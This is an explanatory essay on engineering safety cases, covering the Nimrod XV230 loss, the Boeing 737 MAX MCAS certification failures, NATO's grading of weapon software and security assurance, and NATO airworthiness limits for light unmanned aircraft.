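The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. XV230 was the first to enter service, in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it was supporting NATO and Afghan troops over Helmand Province. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes its last minutes. Within 90 seconds of refuelling in mid-air, the crew had two warnings almost at once, one for fire in the bomb bay and one for smoke or hydraulic mist further back. They sent a mayday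 call and turned towards Kandahar. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board were killed. The crew could not have put out the fire, because it was in a part of the lower fuselage they couldn't reach, with no automatic extinguisher.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). An RAF board had already concluded that fuel collected in a compartment beside one of the tanks and ignited on a hot-air duct at about 400 °C. Most of the wreckage had disappeared, so both inquiries worked from photographs and recordings. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, with a leaking pipe coupling as the next most likely source. The coroner disagreed about the source, but this makes little difference to the safety case, because either way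 fuel could reach a duct hot enough to ignite it.

The manufacturer fitted the original duct in about 1969, extended it in about 1979 to supply an extra air-conditioning unit, and added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave found that design flaws introduced at each stage played a crucial part in the loss.

### What the safety case left open

From September 2002, regulations required a safety case for British military aircraft. For the Nimrod, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the passages of the Review that Pennington quotes in *Normalisation of Deviance*.

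A safety case of this kind depends heavily on its hazard log. Engineers enter each hazard, judge how severe and likely the harm is, and close the entry once they have evidence that the risk is acceptable. BAE left 40% of the Nimrod's hazards open and 30% unclassified, according to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE had not properly assessed hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air duct, and had left it open and unclassified.

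At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open. The project team accepted the work without reading the reports carefully. It then rated the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable", though Haddon-Cave said the hazard plainly was not. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

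The engineers had identified the fire hazard, but its rating was wrong, and three organisations let it stand. Staff at the Nimrod's base were best placed to dispute the rating, but they did not know the original safety case existed. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation repeats this finding from Haddon-Cave, whose list of common safety-case faults it reproduces for its inspectors. The safety case was fully accessible only from one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

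### Thirty years as evidence

Haddon-Cave traced the carelessness to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. If everyone already accepts the conclusion, writing the argument becomes routine paperwork. He found the same fault in safety cases generally, and called them self-fulfilling prophecies because they argue that an aircraft is safe instead of examining how its hazards might make it unsafe.

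The belief was also statistically unsound. A hypothetical fleet of 40 aircraft that each fly 400 hours a year accumulates 480,000 hours in 30 years. If none has been lost to a particular kind of fire, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/480,000, or one loss in 160,000 hours. The fleet flies that many hours in ten years, so its clean record is compatible with losing an aircraft to that kind of fire every decade.

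Even that bound assumes the aircraft and its use stayed the same. Only the hours after 1989 are evidence about the permanent refuelling equipment, so the relevant record is 17 years long and the bound becomes one loss in about 91,000 hours. During those years the RAF also began using its Nimrods more intensively, over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan, and the aircraft were getting older. More flying would eventually have revealed the hazard, but probably by causing the accident.

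Other evidence was available before the fire. The Nimrod fleet had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, the hot-air duct on another Nimrod ruptured. An engineer who compared those records with a drawing of the compartment would have had good reason to reject the "tolerable" rating.

The project team had little time for such work. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's Review, describes years of reorganisation and a target of cutting the defence logistics organisation's costs by 20%. A review team had warned in 1998 that the Nimrod force was trying to sustain its old level of activity with far fewer people. Notes of a meeting that September describe the concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave thought the pressure partly explained the failures of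 the team's leaders but did not excuse them. The pressure also limits what a better method could have achieved, because improving a report's format does not make people read it more carefully.

### A system that pushed the nose down

In 2011 Boeing was losing ground to the Airbus A320neo, a more fuel-efficient aircraft, and believed it had no time to design a new one. Instead, it put larger engines on its existing 737. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift.

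Boeing's remedy was a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It read the angle of attack from a small vane on the side of the nose. If the angle was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It could repeat this if the reading stayed high. The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time.

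On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both accidents, the angle-of-attack vane that MCAS relied on gave a falsely high reading, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account of how this design was approved. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's findings about the design are less open to that charge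 than its overall judgment of Boeing and the FAA, because they draw largely on Boeing's own emails and engineering documents.

### How one assumption allowed one sensor

The first version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees, and it acted only at high speed, when a second instrument also measured an unusual load on the aircraft. Flight tests then showed poor handling at low speed as well, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation, and dropped the load condition. After these changes, a false reading from one vane was enough to trigger a movement four times as large.

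The redesign did not change the severity class. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic, and as hazardous only in an extreme manoeuvre. It reasoned that the pilots would notice the stabiliser moving and correct it within about four seconds, using the trim switches on the control column and, if necessary, cutting power to the stabiliser motor.

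Because Boeing rated the condition major, it could rely on one sensor if that sensor failed rarely enough. Had Boeing rated the condition catastrophic, it could not have relied on a single vane, because the FAA doesn't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic condition.

To see how much depended on the pilots, suppose that false activations happened as often as the class permits, about once in 100,000 flight hours. A fleet of 400 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have 12 a year. If one crew in 20 failed to recover, the fleet would lose an aircraft roughly every 20 months. To limit crashes to one in a billion flight hours, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would require testing about 30,000 crews without warning and having every crew recover.

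Boeing already had evidence against the assumption. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing never told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots about this. A single failure by a professional test pilot is hard to reconcile with a rate of one in 10,000, although one slow response does not show how often crews would be slow.

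In 2015, engineers also questioned the reliance on a single sensor. In 2016, there were concerns about false readings and about whether a pilot could counteract repeated activations. One person who raised concerns was an authorised representative, a Boeing employee whom the FAA had empowered to check compliance on its behalf. Colleagues did not investigate these concerns thoroughly, and dismissed some of them. Boeing did not pass them on to the FAA, and no rule specifically required it to. The project's chief engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it used a single vane or that it could activate repeatedly.

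Pilots knew even less. Boeing's managers approved the redesign on 30 March 2016. Within hours, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual, and the FAA agreed. Cheaper pilot training was part of the motive. As early as 2013, Boeing had tried to avoid defining MCAS as a new function because doing so would have meant higher costs and more training. The safety assessment therefore depended on pilots responding quickly to MCAS, which they had not been told about.

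### Why more of the same tests would have missed it

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, reported in 2019 that the stabiliser moved without a command in these tests, but that they did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause the movement. In a real aircraft, that reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to find the stabiliser problem among all the others.

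Repeating Boeing's test many more times would have measured the response time more precisely, but still in the wrong situation. Ordinary software tests would not have helped much either, because MCAS was supposed to push the nose down when it received a high reading, and it did. The committee found that the design violated Boeing's own requirement that MCAS must "not interfere with dive recovery". A test of that requirement could have exposed the fault, but only if someone had thought to include a false reading.

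A fault tree starting from "one vane reads high" would have been more useful than more repetitions, provided that the analysts traced the fault's effects through to the cockpit. They would have had to list every warning that came with the reading, then check the assumed pilot response under those conditions.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX complied with the rules. The committee took two crashes of a compliant aircraft as clear evidence that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. That conclusion was hasty, because Boeing withheld the 2012 simulator result and regulators could not weigh evidence they never received. But the rules were flawed in not specifically requiring Boeing to share its engineers' doubts about MCAS.

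### What the authorities changed

The British government accepted almost all of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations. In December 2009 the Defence Secretary set out plans for a military aviation authority, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). Haddon-Cave also wanted safety cases renamed "Risk Cases", kept short and written in-house, so that the people writing them would focus on what could go wrong.

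The UK Ministry of Defence has kept the name "safety case", and its *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) still defines one as a compelling argument "that a system is safe". It requires staff to assess the cases for large, complex systems with a tool that looks for gaps, and calls for independent review "where necessary". For old equipment without a safety case, it advises that the majority of hazards, "and most likely all", should already have been identified and controlled. This is uncomfortably close to the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". But the procedure also calls for a fresh review of the likely risks, using accident and defect records, which is what the Nimrod needed.

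The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in the United States in November 2020, after Boeing redesigned MCAS. The new version compares the readings from both angle-of-attack vanes and does not act if they disagree. It also activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and how that system can fail. For significant design changes, the act directs the FAA to require a safety assessment that covers effects on the whole aircraft and uses realistic pilot response times. The manufacturer must update the assessment after each further change and give the FAA the underlying data and assumptions. These provisions closely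 match the MCAS failures. The act also gives the FAA more control over which company employees may act on the agency's behalf.

The FAA's 2024 rule on system safety assessments responds less directly to MCAS. It makes the criteria more consistent across an aircraft's systems and brings them closer to the European ones. Its main new restrictions concern hidden failures, especially those that leave an aircraft one further failure away from catastrophe. The accompanying guidance still lets analysts assume that the crew will respond correctly to a recognisable warning. Boeing's assessment could have claimed this for MCAS, so the protection now comes from having to justify the claim to someone outside the company.

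### Whether safety cases invite the mistake

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-author of the experiment with 27 programs, is the best-known critic of safety cases. She argues that they invite confirmation bias, because someone whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook the rest. She would rather have analysts search for ways the system could cause harm.

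The Nimrod fits her criticism well, but defenders of safety cases also use it as support. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites Haddon-Cave's finding that a properly prepared safety case would have saved XV230, and concludes that safety cases are crucial if people use them effectively. The finding is credible for this aircraft, because H73 was already in the log and needed only a competent assessment. It is weaker as a general defence of safety cases, because if every failure counts as a safety case done badly, no accident can count against the method.

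The 737 MAX is a better answer to Leveson. The FAA does not require a single argument that an airliner is safe, and it approved the aircraft without an explicit safety case. Boeing showed compliance one requirement at a time, and its engineers still favoured a convenient assumption over a contrary test result. So the safety case format is not the only cause of the bias. A safety case should at least include the claim that pilots will respond in four seconds alongside its evidence, so that a reviewer can see how thin the evidence is. But an explicit argument can also hide a weak step. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has found safety cases that make an unsupported assumption early on, for example that two systems are far enough apart to survive a fire, and later treat it as fact.

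Independent review, the usual remedy, failed on the Nimrod, where QinetiQ was the reviewer. A reviewer has to read the work, understand it and have the power to reject it. The FAA's specialists read and understood a design change to the Boeing 787 but could not stop it. Boeing had decided to remove copper foil that protected the wings against lightning, and had built about 40 sets of wings without it before getting approval. On 22 February 2019 the FAA office that oversees Boeing rejected the change because its experts thought it raised the risk of igniting the fuel. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. On the 737 MAX, according to the committee, managers overruled 18 FAA officials in a dispute over protecting the rudder cable if an engine broke apart.

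Another remedy is to write the counter-arguments into the safety case, so that each important claim comes with the best reasons to doubt it and an answer to each. Next to "pilots will correct the stabiliser within four seconds", the company would have had to record the ten-second response of 2012 and explain why it did not matter. It could still have left the result out, but the omission would have been harder to pass off as an oversight in a document meant to contain exactly that kind of evidence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation similarly tells inspectors to expect a balanced account, with the uncertainties and weaknesses explained openly in the summary or main conclusions.

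How well safety cases work is mostly a matter of opinion. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a reply to Leveson about offshore oil and gas, calls her paper "a little unbalanced at times" because it gave the Nimrod significantly more coverage than it gave other commentators and researchers. The reply adds that published data, for example from the North Sea, did not support one of her statements. Accident data from a whole industry are better evidence than one notorious case, but it is hard to use them to separate the effect of safety cases from that of everything else that changed offshore after the Piper Alpha platform burned in 1988. The academic paper *Safety Cases* sets out what a proper answer would need, including an account of how safety-case practice is supposed to produce its benefits and research settings for measuring whether it does.

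## NATO's procedure for software in weapon systems

Boeing could rely on a single sensor for MCAS because it had judged a false activation to be less than catastrophic. NATO also grades weapon software by the worst harm it could cause, but combines this with how much control the software has over the hazard. *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (AOP-52, 2016) describes the procedure. Member countries record their agreement to use it in a standardisation agreement, STANAG 4452.

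AOP-52 is a reference document, and national standards take precedence over it. One of these is the US Defense Department's MIL-STD-882, from which NATO took many of its definitions. The 2012 edition, MIL-STD-882E, grades software in much the same way as AOP-52.

### From a hazard to a grade

In a hypothetical example, a missile hangs under an aircraft's wing, and its warhead must not arm until the missile is 300 metres from the aircraft. A program uses the missile's acceleration and the time since release to estimate this distance. Until the estimate reaches 300 metres, the program maintains an inhibit, an electrical block on the arming circuit.

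Analysts start by listing the events that matter for safety. For each one, they ask what would happen if it occurred when it wasn't wanted, failed to occur when needed, or occurred out of order. A missile has to arm at some point, for example, but it is a hazard if it arms while still under the aircraft's wing.

They then look for causes. The accelerometer might read too high, a programmer might confuse feet with metres, or a technician might load the settings for another missile. The software could also mislead the crew by displaying "safe" when the missile is armed. A safety requirement is often the inverse of a cause. For example, a requirement that guards against a faulty accelerometer is that the inhibit must stay in place unless two independent measurements agree.

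The next step is the grade. NATO does not use a failure probability here, because it considers useful probabilities for software errors too difficult to assign. Instead, the safety team looks up the severity of the harm and the software's degree of control in a matrix, which gives an index from 1 (most work) to 5 (least):

| Category | Software's control over the hazard | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
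|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Acts alone, with no possibility of intervention | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| II | Independent safety systems have time to intervene but are not adequate alone, or an operator must act immediately on what the software displays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| III | A person must complete the command, or the software only supplies safety information; several independent safeguards exist either way | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
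| IV | Neither controls safety-related hardware nor supplies safety information | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A weapon that arms under the wing could kill the crew, so the severity is catastrophic. If the program alone controls the inhibit, the program falls in category I and gets index 1. Adding a mechanical lock that engineers do not trust on its own moves the program to category II, but the index stays at 1. With several independent safeguards and a pilot who must complete the arming command, the index rises only to 2.

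A low index means that the software needs more analysis and testing, not that the design is unacceptable. NATO tells each programme to adapt the matrix to its own system at the start. This is sensible, since index 3 looks odd for software with no safety role, but it also lets a programme under pressure reduce the analysis and testing it has to do. A reviewer should therefore check the matrix as well as the grades.

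The grade depends on how people use a program, so it can change even if the code stays the same. NATO gives the example of information systems built to show commanders where troops were. Armies began using them to direct artillery, and then connected them to fire control systems. If the fire control system processes engagement orders automatically, an error in the information system can send shells to the wrong place.

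In another of its examples, coalition troops used a GPS device to send an enemy convoy's position to an attack aircraft. The device briefly lost power, restarted and transmitted its own position instead, and the weapon hit the troops. The device had been intended as a search-and-rescue locator beacon, which is supposed to transmit its own position.

### The work behind each grade

The index determines which tasks NATO recommends at each stage. The main differences are:

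| Index | Design | Code | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety review, critical functions linked to requirements and architecture, fault-tolerant design | Walkthrough, independent review, safety analysis | Independent review, simulated failures, full retesting after changes once units are combined |
| 2 | Prioritised safety review, the same links | Walkthrough, safety analysis of priority modules | As for 1, plus tests of every functional thread in the units |
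| 3 | Minimal safety review | Review of critical functions | Independent review, simulated failures |
| 4 | Minimal safety review | No specific tasks | Independent review, review of safety results |
| 5 | Normal practice | Normal practice | Normal practice |

For the inhibit, at index 1, someone outside the programming team reads the code that compares the estimate with 300 metres. Testers then simulate an accelerometer that is dead, stuck at its maximum or reading double. With the double reading, the estimated distance is twice the true one, so a program that relies on a single accelerometer removes the inhibit at 150 metres. The code matches its specification, but the test shows that the specification needs a second measurement. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS did not include this kind of case.

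NATO says that completing the table "is not sufficient" to show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The safety team must also show that the requirements reduce the risk as intended, that the program implements them properly, and that tests of the finished product confirm it. Certification under a standard such as DO-178B does not guarantee that a supplier has dealt with the safety concerns either.

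### Designing for software that fails

AOP-52 also contains dozens of general design rules, many of them meant to limit the damage when something goes wrong. The missile must power up in a safe state. If the arming circuit needs two signals, they must come from different output registers, because one fault in a shared register could send both. A hazardous function must require at least two distinct operator actions to start and only one to cancel. Programmers fill unused memory with a pattern that returns the system to a safe state if the processor jumps there by mistake.

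NATO requires the program to store "safe" and "armed" as patterns of at least four bits, chosen so that no error in one, two or three bits can turn "safe" into "armed". With a single bit, 0 for safe and 1 for armed, one electrical disturbance could arm the missile. The armed pattern must also not be the inverse of the safe one.

Four bits cannot meet both conditions. The patterns must differ in at least four places so that three bit errors cannot turn one into the other, but two four-bit patterns that differ in four places are inverses of each other, which the other condition forbids. The shortest solution has five bits, such as 01001 for safe and 10111 for armed, which differ in the first four places and agree in the last. If the program finds any of the other 30 patterns, it must report an error and return to the safe state.

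This protects well against stray bit errors but less well against a fault that overwrites the whole pattern. A random five-bit value has a 1 in 32 chance of matching the "armed" pattern, compared with about 1 in 4 billion for a random 32-bit value. Neither length helps if the program miscalculates the distance and writes "armed" itself.

Safety features can also be a danger in combat, for example if an overheating cut-out stops a launcher during an attack. NATO allows a "battle short", which bypasses such features so that the crew can finish the mission. The design must prevent anyone from activating the battle short by accident or without authority. Analysts must identify which conditions it can safely override and verify that the risk is acceptable.

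The protective features need testing too, because they are software themselves. NATO cites a study of a fault-tolerant switching system in which about two-thirds of the failures caused by design faults came from the part that handled errors. Redundancy caused trouble on an experimental F-16 when each flight control channel marked the others as failed. The system did not switch to the aircraft's analogue backup because nobody had anticipated two channels failing at once.

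### The tests and the analysis that goes with them

NATO calls testing "necessary but not sufficient", because tests can only sample the states a non-trivial system might enter. It wants much of the testing of critical software to focus on injected faults, values at and beyond the permitted limits, and the inputs most closely related to hazards.

The order of events also matters. Suppose the pilot starts to release the missile, cancels, and releases it an hour later. If the program kept the time from the cancelled attempt, it could remove the inhibit immediately. A test that always starts with a freshly switched-on missile would never find this fault. Testers should therefore try long and strange sequences, including some that the developers consider impossible, because the program may not handle situations the developers overlooked. NATO also suggests choosing some inputs at random from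 realistic scenarios, so that the developers' assumptions do not limit the choice.

How long the tests run also depends on how long the system is expected to run. A Patriot missile battery failed at Dhahran during the Gulf War after its software had run continuously for more than 100 hours. Its developers had designed and tested it for at most 24 hours. NATO now recommends showing that a system can run for 1.5 times the specified period. For the Patriot, that would have been 36 hours, still far too short. A better safeguard is NATO's separate recommendation to analyse what happens when the system exceeds its expected running time, for example whether small clock errors accumulate.

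Analysis of the code can range from a quick inspection to a mathematical proof, or even to tracing machine instructions through the processor. NATO gives an order of preference for the evidence that should carry the main safety argument for complex programmable electronics:

1. Analysis showing that dangerous faults are absent and that the safety requirements are met.
2. Statistical analysis of operation or realistic demonstrations.
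3. Other demonstrations and reviews.
4. Signs of good design, and evidence about the development process.

Developers of the inhibit might prove that it never clears while the estimate is below 300 metres. That proof is analysis, the first kind of evidence, but it covers only the estimate, so a faulty accelerometer could still make the inhibit clear too early. NATO therefore wants a different kind of evidence, such as a demonstration, alongside any analysis. Records of how carefully people worked rank last. They can support the main argument but cannot replace direct evidence about the product. DO-178C gives such records much more weight.

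NATO grades software because it doubts that anyone can assign useful probabilities to software errors, yet it also wants numerical safety requirements for complex electronics and numerical evidence that they are met. Gathering that evidence may be feasible for a function that acts once per launch. If the limit is one premature arming in a million releases, the rule of three requires 3 million releases without a failure. A simulator that runs one release per second would need 35 days. The team would then have to justify the differences between the simulator and a real launch, which would probably be the weakest part of the argument.

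### Software from somewhere else

The inhibit program might run on a commercial operating system, which the missile's developers did not write and cannot inspect. NATO expects them to treat such software as rigorously as any other software handling the same hazard. This is difficult because suppliers usually provide only a compiled program and a user manual. Testers can send the program inputs and observe the outputs, but a timing fault found this way may be hard to reproduce.

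The developers can compensate by putting the operating system under heavy load and feeding it invalid inputs. They can also write a wrapper, a layer of their own code that checks what passes between the operating system and the rest of the missile. Whatever they do, their tests must ensure that no single failure of commercial software can cause a hazard, and that such software is never the only control on a hazard.

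A good service record counts only if the data are reliable and come from similar applications over similar periods. Trouble-free use on millions of office computers would be little evidence that software is safe in a missile. The record must also apply to the version the developers plan to use, and somebody must have been reporting problems effectively. Commercial software almost always contains functions the weapon does not need, but removing them can disturb other parts in ways the developers cannot foresee. If they remove any, NATO asks them to verify and validate the whole system again.

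### What the report must contain

NATO uses the term "safety case" for the whole body of evidence and "safety assessment report" for the structured argument based on it. The report is also a summary for the people who must decide whether to proceed. It describes the system, its main hazards, the safety requirements and the evidence for each, any requirements that are unlikely to be met, and the remaining risk. An appropriate authority must then accept that risk.

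For the inhibit, the report would have to include the assumption that the aircraft flies straight after releasing the missile. If it turns and follows the missile, the two may be much closer together than the program estimates. The report would then need either an instruction to pilots not to make that turn or an explanation of why it is safe. NATO also wants a section for operators that covers the limits on use and the main risks, and the staff at the Nimrod's base had nothing like this.

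The report must also include any evidence that might invalidate the safety case, like Boeing's 2012 simulator result, and describe what the team did about it. NATO expects independent reviewers to scrutinize the claims, arguments and evidence.

### Assurance against an attacker

NATO's (2017) guidebook AEP-67, *Engineering for System Assurance in NATO Programmes*, covers only security, although its title suggests a broader version of AOP-52. Its subjects include keeping information confidential, preventing unauthorised changes and checking who is using a system. It explicitly excludes safety assurance, although NATO points out that an intelligent adversary may be able to subvert a system's safety if its security is inadequate. For example, an adversary could change the missile's arming distance from 300 metres to 3 metres.

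The guidebook asks for an assurance case, which is built like a safety case but applies to security claims. Its executive summary, quoted in *When Assurance Cases Are Needed For Security* (Winstead, 2025), describes the assurance case as the way to show that a system will meet its prioritised requirements and work as intended in its real environment, with as little risk of exploitation as possible.

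A task list for the missile might include installing a checksum, testing the maintenance port and training the staff. A checksum is a number calculated from stored data, and recalculating it later gives a different number if the data have changed. This can detect accidental corruption, but an attacker who can change the distance may also be able to replace the checksum with one that matches. The team could therefore complete every task and still leave the missile open to attack.

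An assurance case starts from the claim that no unauthorised person can change the distance. The supporting argument might be that changes can enter only through the maintenance port, that the port accepts only files signed with a secret key, and that only two people can use the key. The evidence would include circuit drawings, tests with wrongly signed files and records of who held the key. A reviewer can challenge each step, for example by asking whether the factory kept a copy of the key. The team chooses tasks that help support the argument and can drop those that support no claim.

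This takes more judgement than following a list. Winstead prefers a checklist where one is adequate, because approvals are then easier to finish on time. He considers a checklist adequate for established technology, simple and predictable designs, and limited consequences. An assurance case is necessary for novel technology, complex designs that are hard to understand intuitively, and severe consequences.

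Winstead supports the method partly with a 2017 study by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, who examined case studies and interviewed experts. By his summary, they found good support for the claim that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, but only a "maybe" for the claim that they are more efficient. Expert interviews are reasonable evidence about how a method works in practice, but they can't show how many accidents or attacks it prevents.

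### When a learned component controls the arming

Suppose the missile's developers replace the distance calculation with a neural network that uses images from a rear-facing camera to determine when the aircraft is far enough away. If the network alone controls the inhibit, it gets index 1, the same grade as the original program, because the grade in the matrix doesn't depend on how the software was made. This is reasonable, since premature arming is just as dangerous whether the mistake came from a programmer or from training.

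For index 1, NATO wants every line of code to correspond to a design requirement and a test procedure. As with tracing under DO-178C, developers could do this for the arithmetic that runs the network but not for its learned weights. They could therefore complete most of the code tasks and still learn very little about whether the network is safe.

The tests are easier to apply to a network, because testers can measure the true distance at each moment and compare it with the network's decision. They can also cover the lens, point the camera at the sun or use an aircraft that was not in the training images. But NATO gives more weight to analysis showing the absence of dangerous faults than to demonstrations, and this analysis is usually much harder to provide for a network. A learned component is therefore least able to satisfy the grade that requires the most code analysis.

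Under MIL-STD-882E, a programme that leaves the required tasks for its highest software grade unspecified or incomplete must document the software's contribution to system risk as high. An honest team could record the code analysis of its network as incomplete, and somebody with authority would then have to decide whether to accept the risk. A team could avoid that decision by reviewing the network's arithmetic and marking the analysis complete.

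Developers have a strong incentive to give the network less authority. Adding safeguards will not take the index above 2 as long as the network can contribute to a catastrophic hazard. Developers could instead keep the original distance program, with its own sensors and a separate connection to the arming circuit, and allow the network only to delay arming. A wrong answer from the network could then leave the missile unarmed but could not arm it early. If the programme rates an unarmed missile as a marginal hazard and has several independent safeguards against the resulting harm, the index is 4, which involves no specific code tasks.

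That result depends on the safeguards being independent. A second network trained on the same images might make the same mistakes. A human operator may not be a strong safeguard either. NATO warns that each new generation of users tends to trust computers more, and that many now believe the computer over their own senses. NATO offers no data for this, but the warning is a good reason to test whether operators would reject a wrong recommendation before counting them as a safeguard.

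If a network keeps learning after delivery, changes to its learned numbers can alter the missile's behaviour as much as rewriting the program would. Earlier tests would then have been run on a version that no longer exists. NATO requires designers to prevent software from modifying its own code, but developers might argue that this rule does not apply to the learned numbers because they are technically data.

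Under Winstead's 2025 criteria, a network that controls arming needs an argued case because such a network is novel, hard to understand and dangerous if wrong. His advice concerns security and does not single out machine learning, but it suggests that the case would have to establish four properties, which he adapted from work involving NASA and the FAA. The specified behaviour must be what people actually want, and the implementation must match that specification under foreseeable conditions. Anything extra in the implementation must have no unacceptable effect, and later changes must preserve the other three properties.

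For the missile, the first property is manageable because the developers can specify a distance. For the second, the team needs evidence that covers weather, lighting and aircraft types, and has to justify why its sample is wide enough. The third is harder still, because a network may have learned to respond to something irrelevant, such as the colour of the sky in its training images. In ordinary software, an engineer can look for a function that no requirement calls for, but a network has no separate piece of code for such a response that a reviewer could find and remove.

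## NATO's rules for unmanned aircraft

NATO uses failure probabilities for unmanned aircraft, although it avoids them when grading weapon software. Because nobody is on board, the rules mainly protect people on the ground. The danger to them depends partly on the aircraft's weight, so light and heavier types have separate rules.

Fixed-wing unmanned aircraft of up to 150 kg come under AEP-83, which member countries agree to use through the standardisation agreement STANAG 4703. Heavier fixed-wing aircraft come under STANAG 4671. The figures below come from the 2014 edition of AEP-83, *Light Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements* (2014), which NATO replaced in 2016 and again in October 2023. The current edition, *Light Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements* (2023), covers the same range of aircraft, but a manufacturer applying today would have to check every figure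 against it.

The light rules apply only to aircraft that could hit the ground with more than 66 joules of energy. Below that, NATO does not expect a strike on an unprotected person to be fatal, and it calls the figure conservative. A 1 kg aircraft reaches 66 joules at 11.5 metres per second, and a 50 kg aircraft at 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walking pace.

### A limit that depends on weight

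For an aircraft between 15 and 150 kg, the 2014 edition sets the limit with a formula:

P = 0.0015 / m,

where m is the maximum take-off mass in kilograms and P is the highest acceptable probability, per flight hour, of a catastrophic event from all causes together. Below 15 kg the limit stays at 10⁻⁴. For a 50 kg aircraft it is

0.0015 / 50 = 3 × 10⁻⁵,

or one catastrophic event in about 33,000 flight hours.

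For every aircraft in this range, mass multiplied by the permitted probability of losing control is 1.5 grams per flight hour, so a 150 kg aircraft has to be ten times more reliable than a 15 kg one. This assumes that harm grows in proportion to mass, which is only roughly true because harm also depends on the aircraft's speed and where it comes down.

The limits on catastrophic events for airliners and light unmanned aircraft apply to different outcomes. A catastrophic event for an airliner means deaths. For a light unmanned aircraft, NATO's definition covers any uncontrolled flight or uncontrolled crash, even into an empty field, as well as any failure that may kill the crew or ground staff.

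As with Concorde, the total is then divided among the individual failure conditions. The manufacturer can estimate how many catastrophic ones the aircraft has, or simply assume ten. With ten, each gets a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶, and the limits for the milder classes follow in steps of ten:

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour at 50 kg | Minimum software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Uncontrolled flight or crash | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | B |
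| Hazardous | Forced landing that may destroy the aircraft but should kill nobody | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Major | Emergency landing on a site chosen in advance, where nobody should be seriously hurt | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | D |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | 3 × 10⁻³ | D |

The number ten is as arbitrary as Concorde's hundred, but it matters less here because the manufacturer must also add up the contributions of the aircraft, the control station, the radio link and everything else, and show that the total does not exceed 3 × 10⁻⁵.

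For a 50 kg unmanned aircraft, NATO counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 3,000 times the figure for an airliner. NATO relaxes the software requirements much less. It accepts either DO-178B or AOP-52, its own procedure for weapon software, and asks for level B where an airliner would need level A. DO-178C sets almost as many objectives for level B as for level A. Manufacturers can justify a lower level through the system's design, for example by adding a separate monitor.

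### Getting a 50 kg aircraft approved

Showing a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ through flight tests alone takes 100,000 hours without a catastrophic event, by the rule of three. Five test aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would need 20 years, which is too long for most manufacturers. A more realistic programme of 500 hours would support a rate of only 6 × 10⁻³, 200 times the limit.

NATO requires flight tests across all the intended conditions of use but does not set a number of flight hours. It also expects other evidence, which can include calculations, ground tests, operating experience, design reviews and records of the development process. NATO chose this mixture because light unmanned aircraft vary too much for one detailed set of design rules. For most requirements, it suggests an argument and supporting evidence, and a manufacturer can propose a different argument if the result is comparably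 safe.

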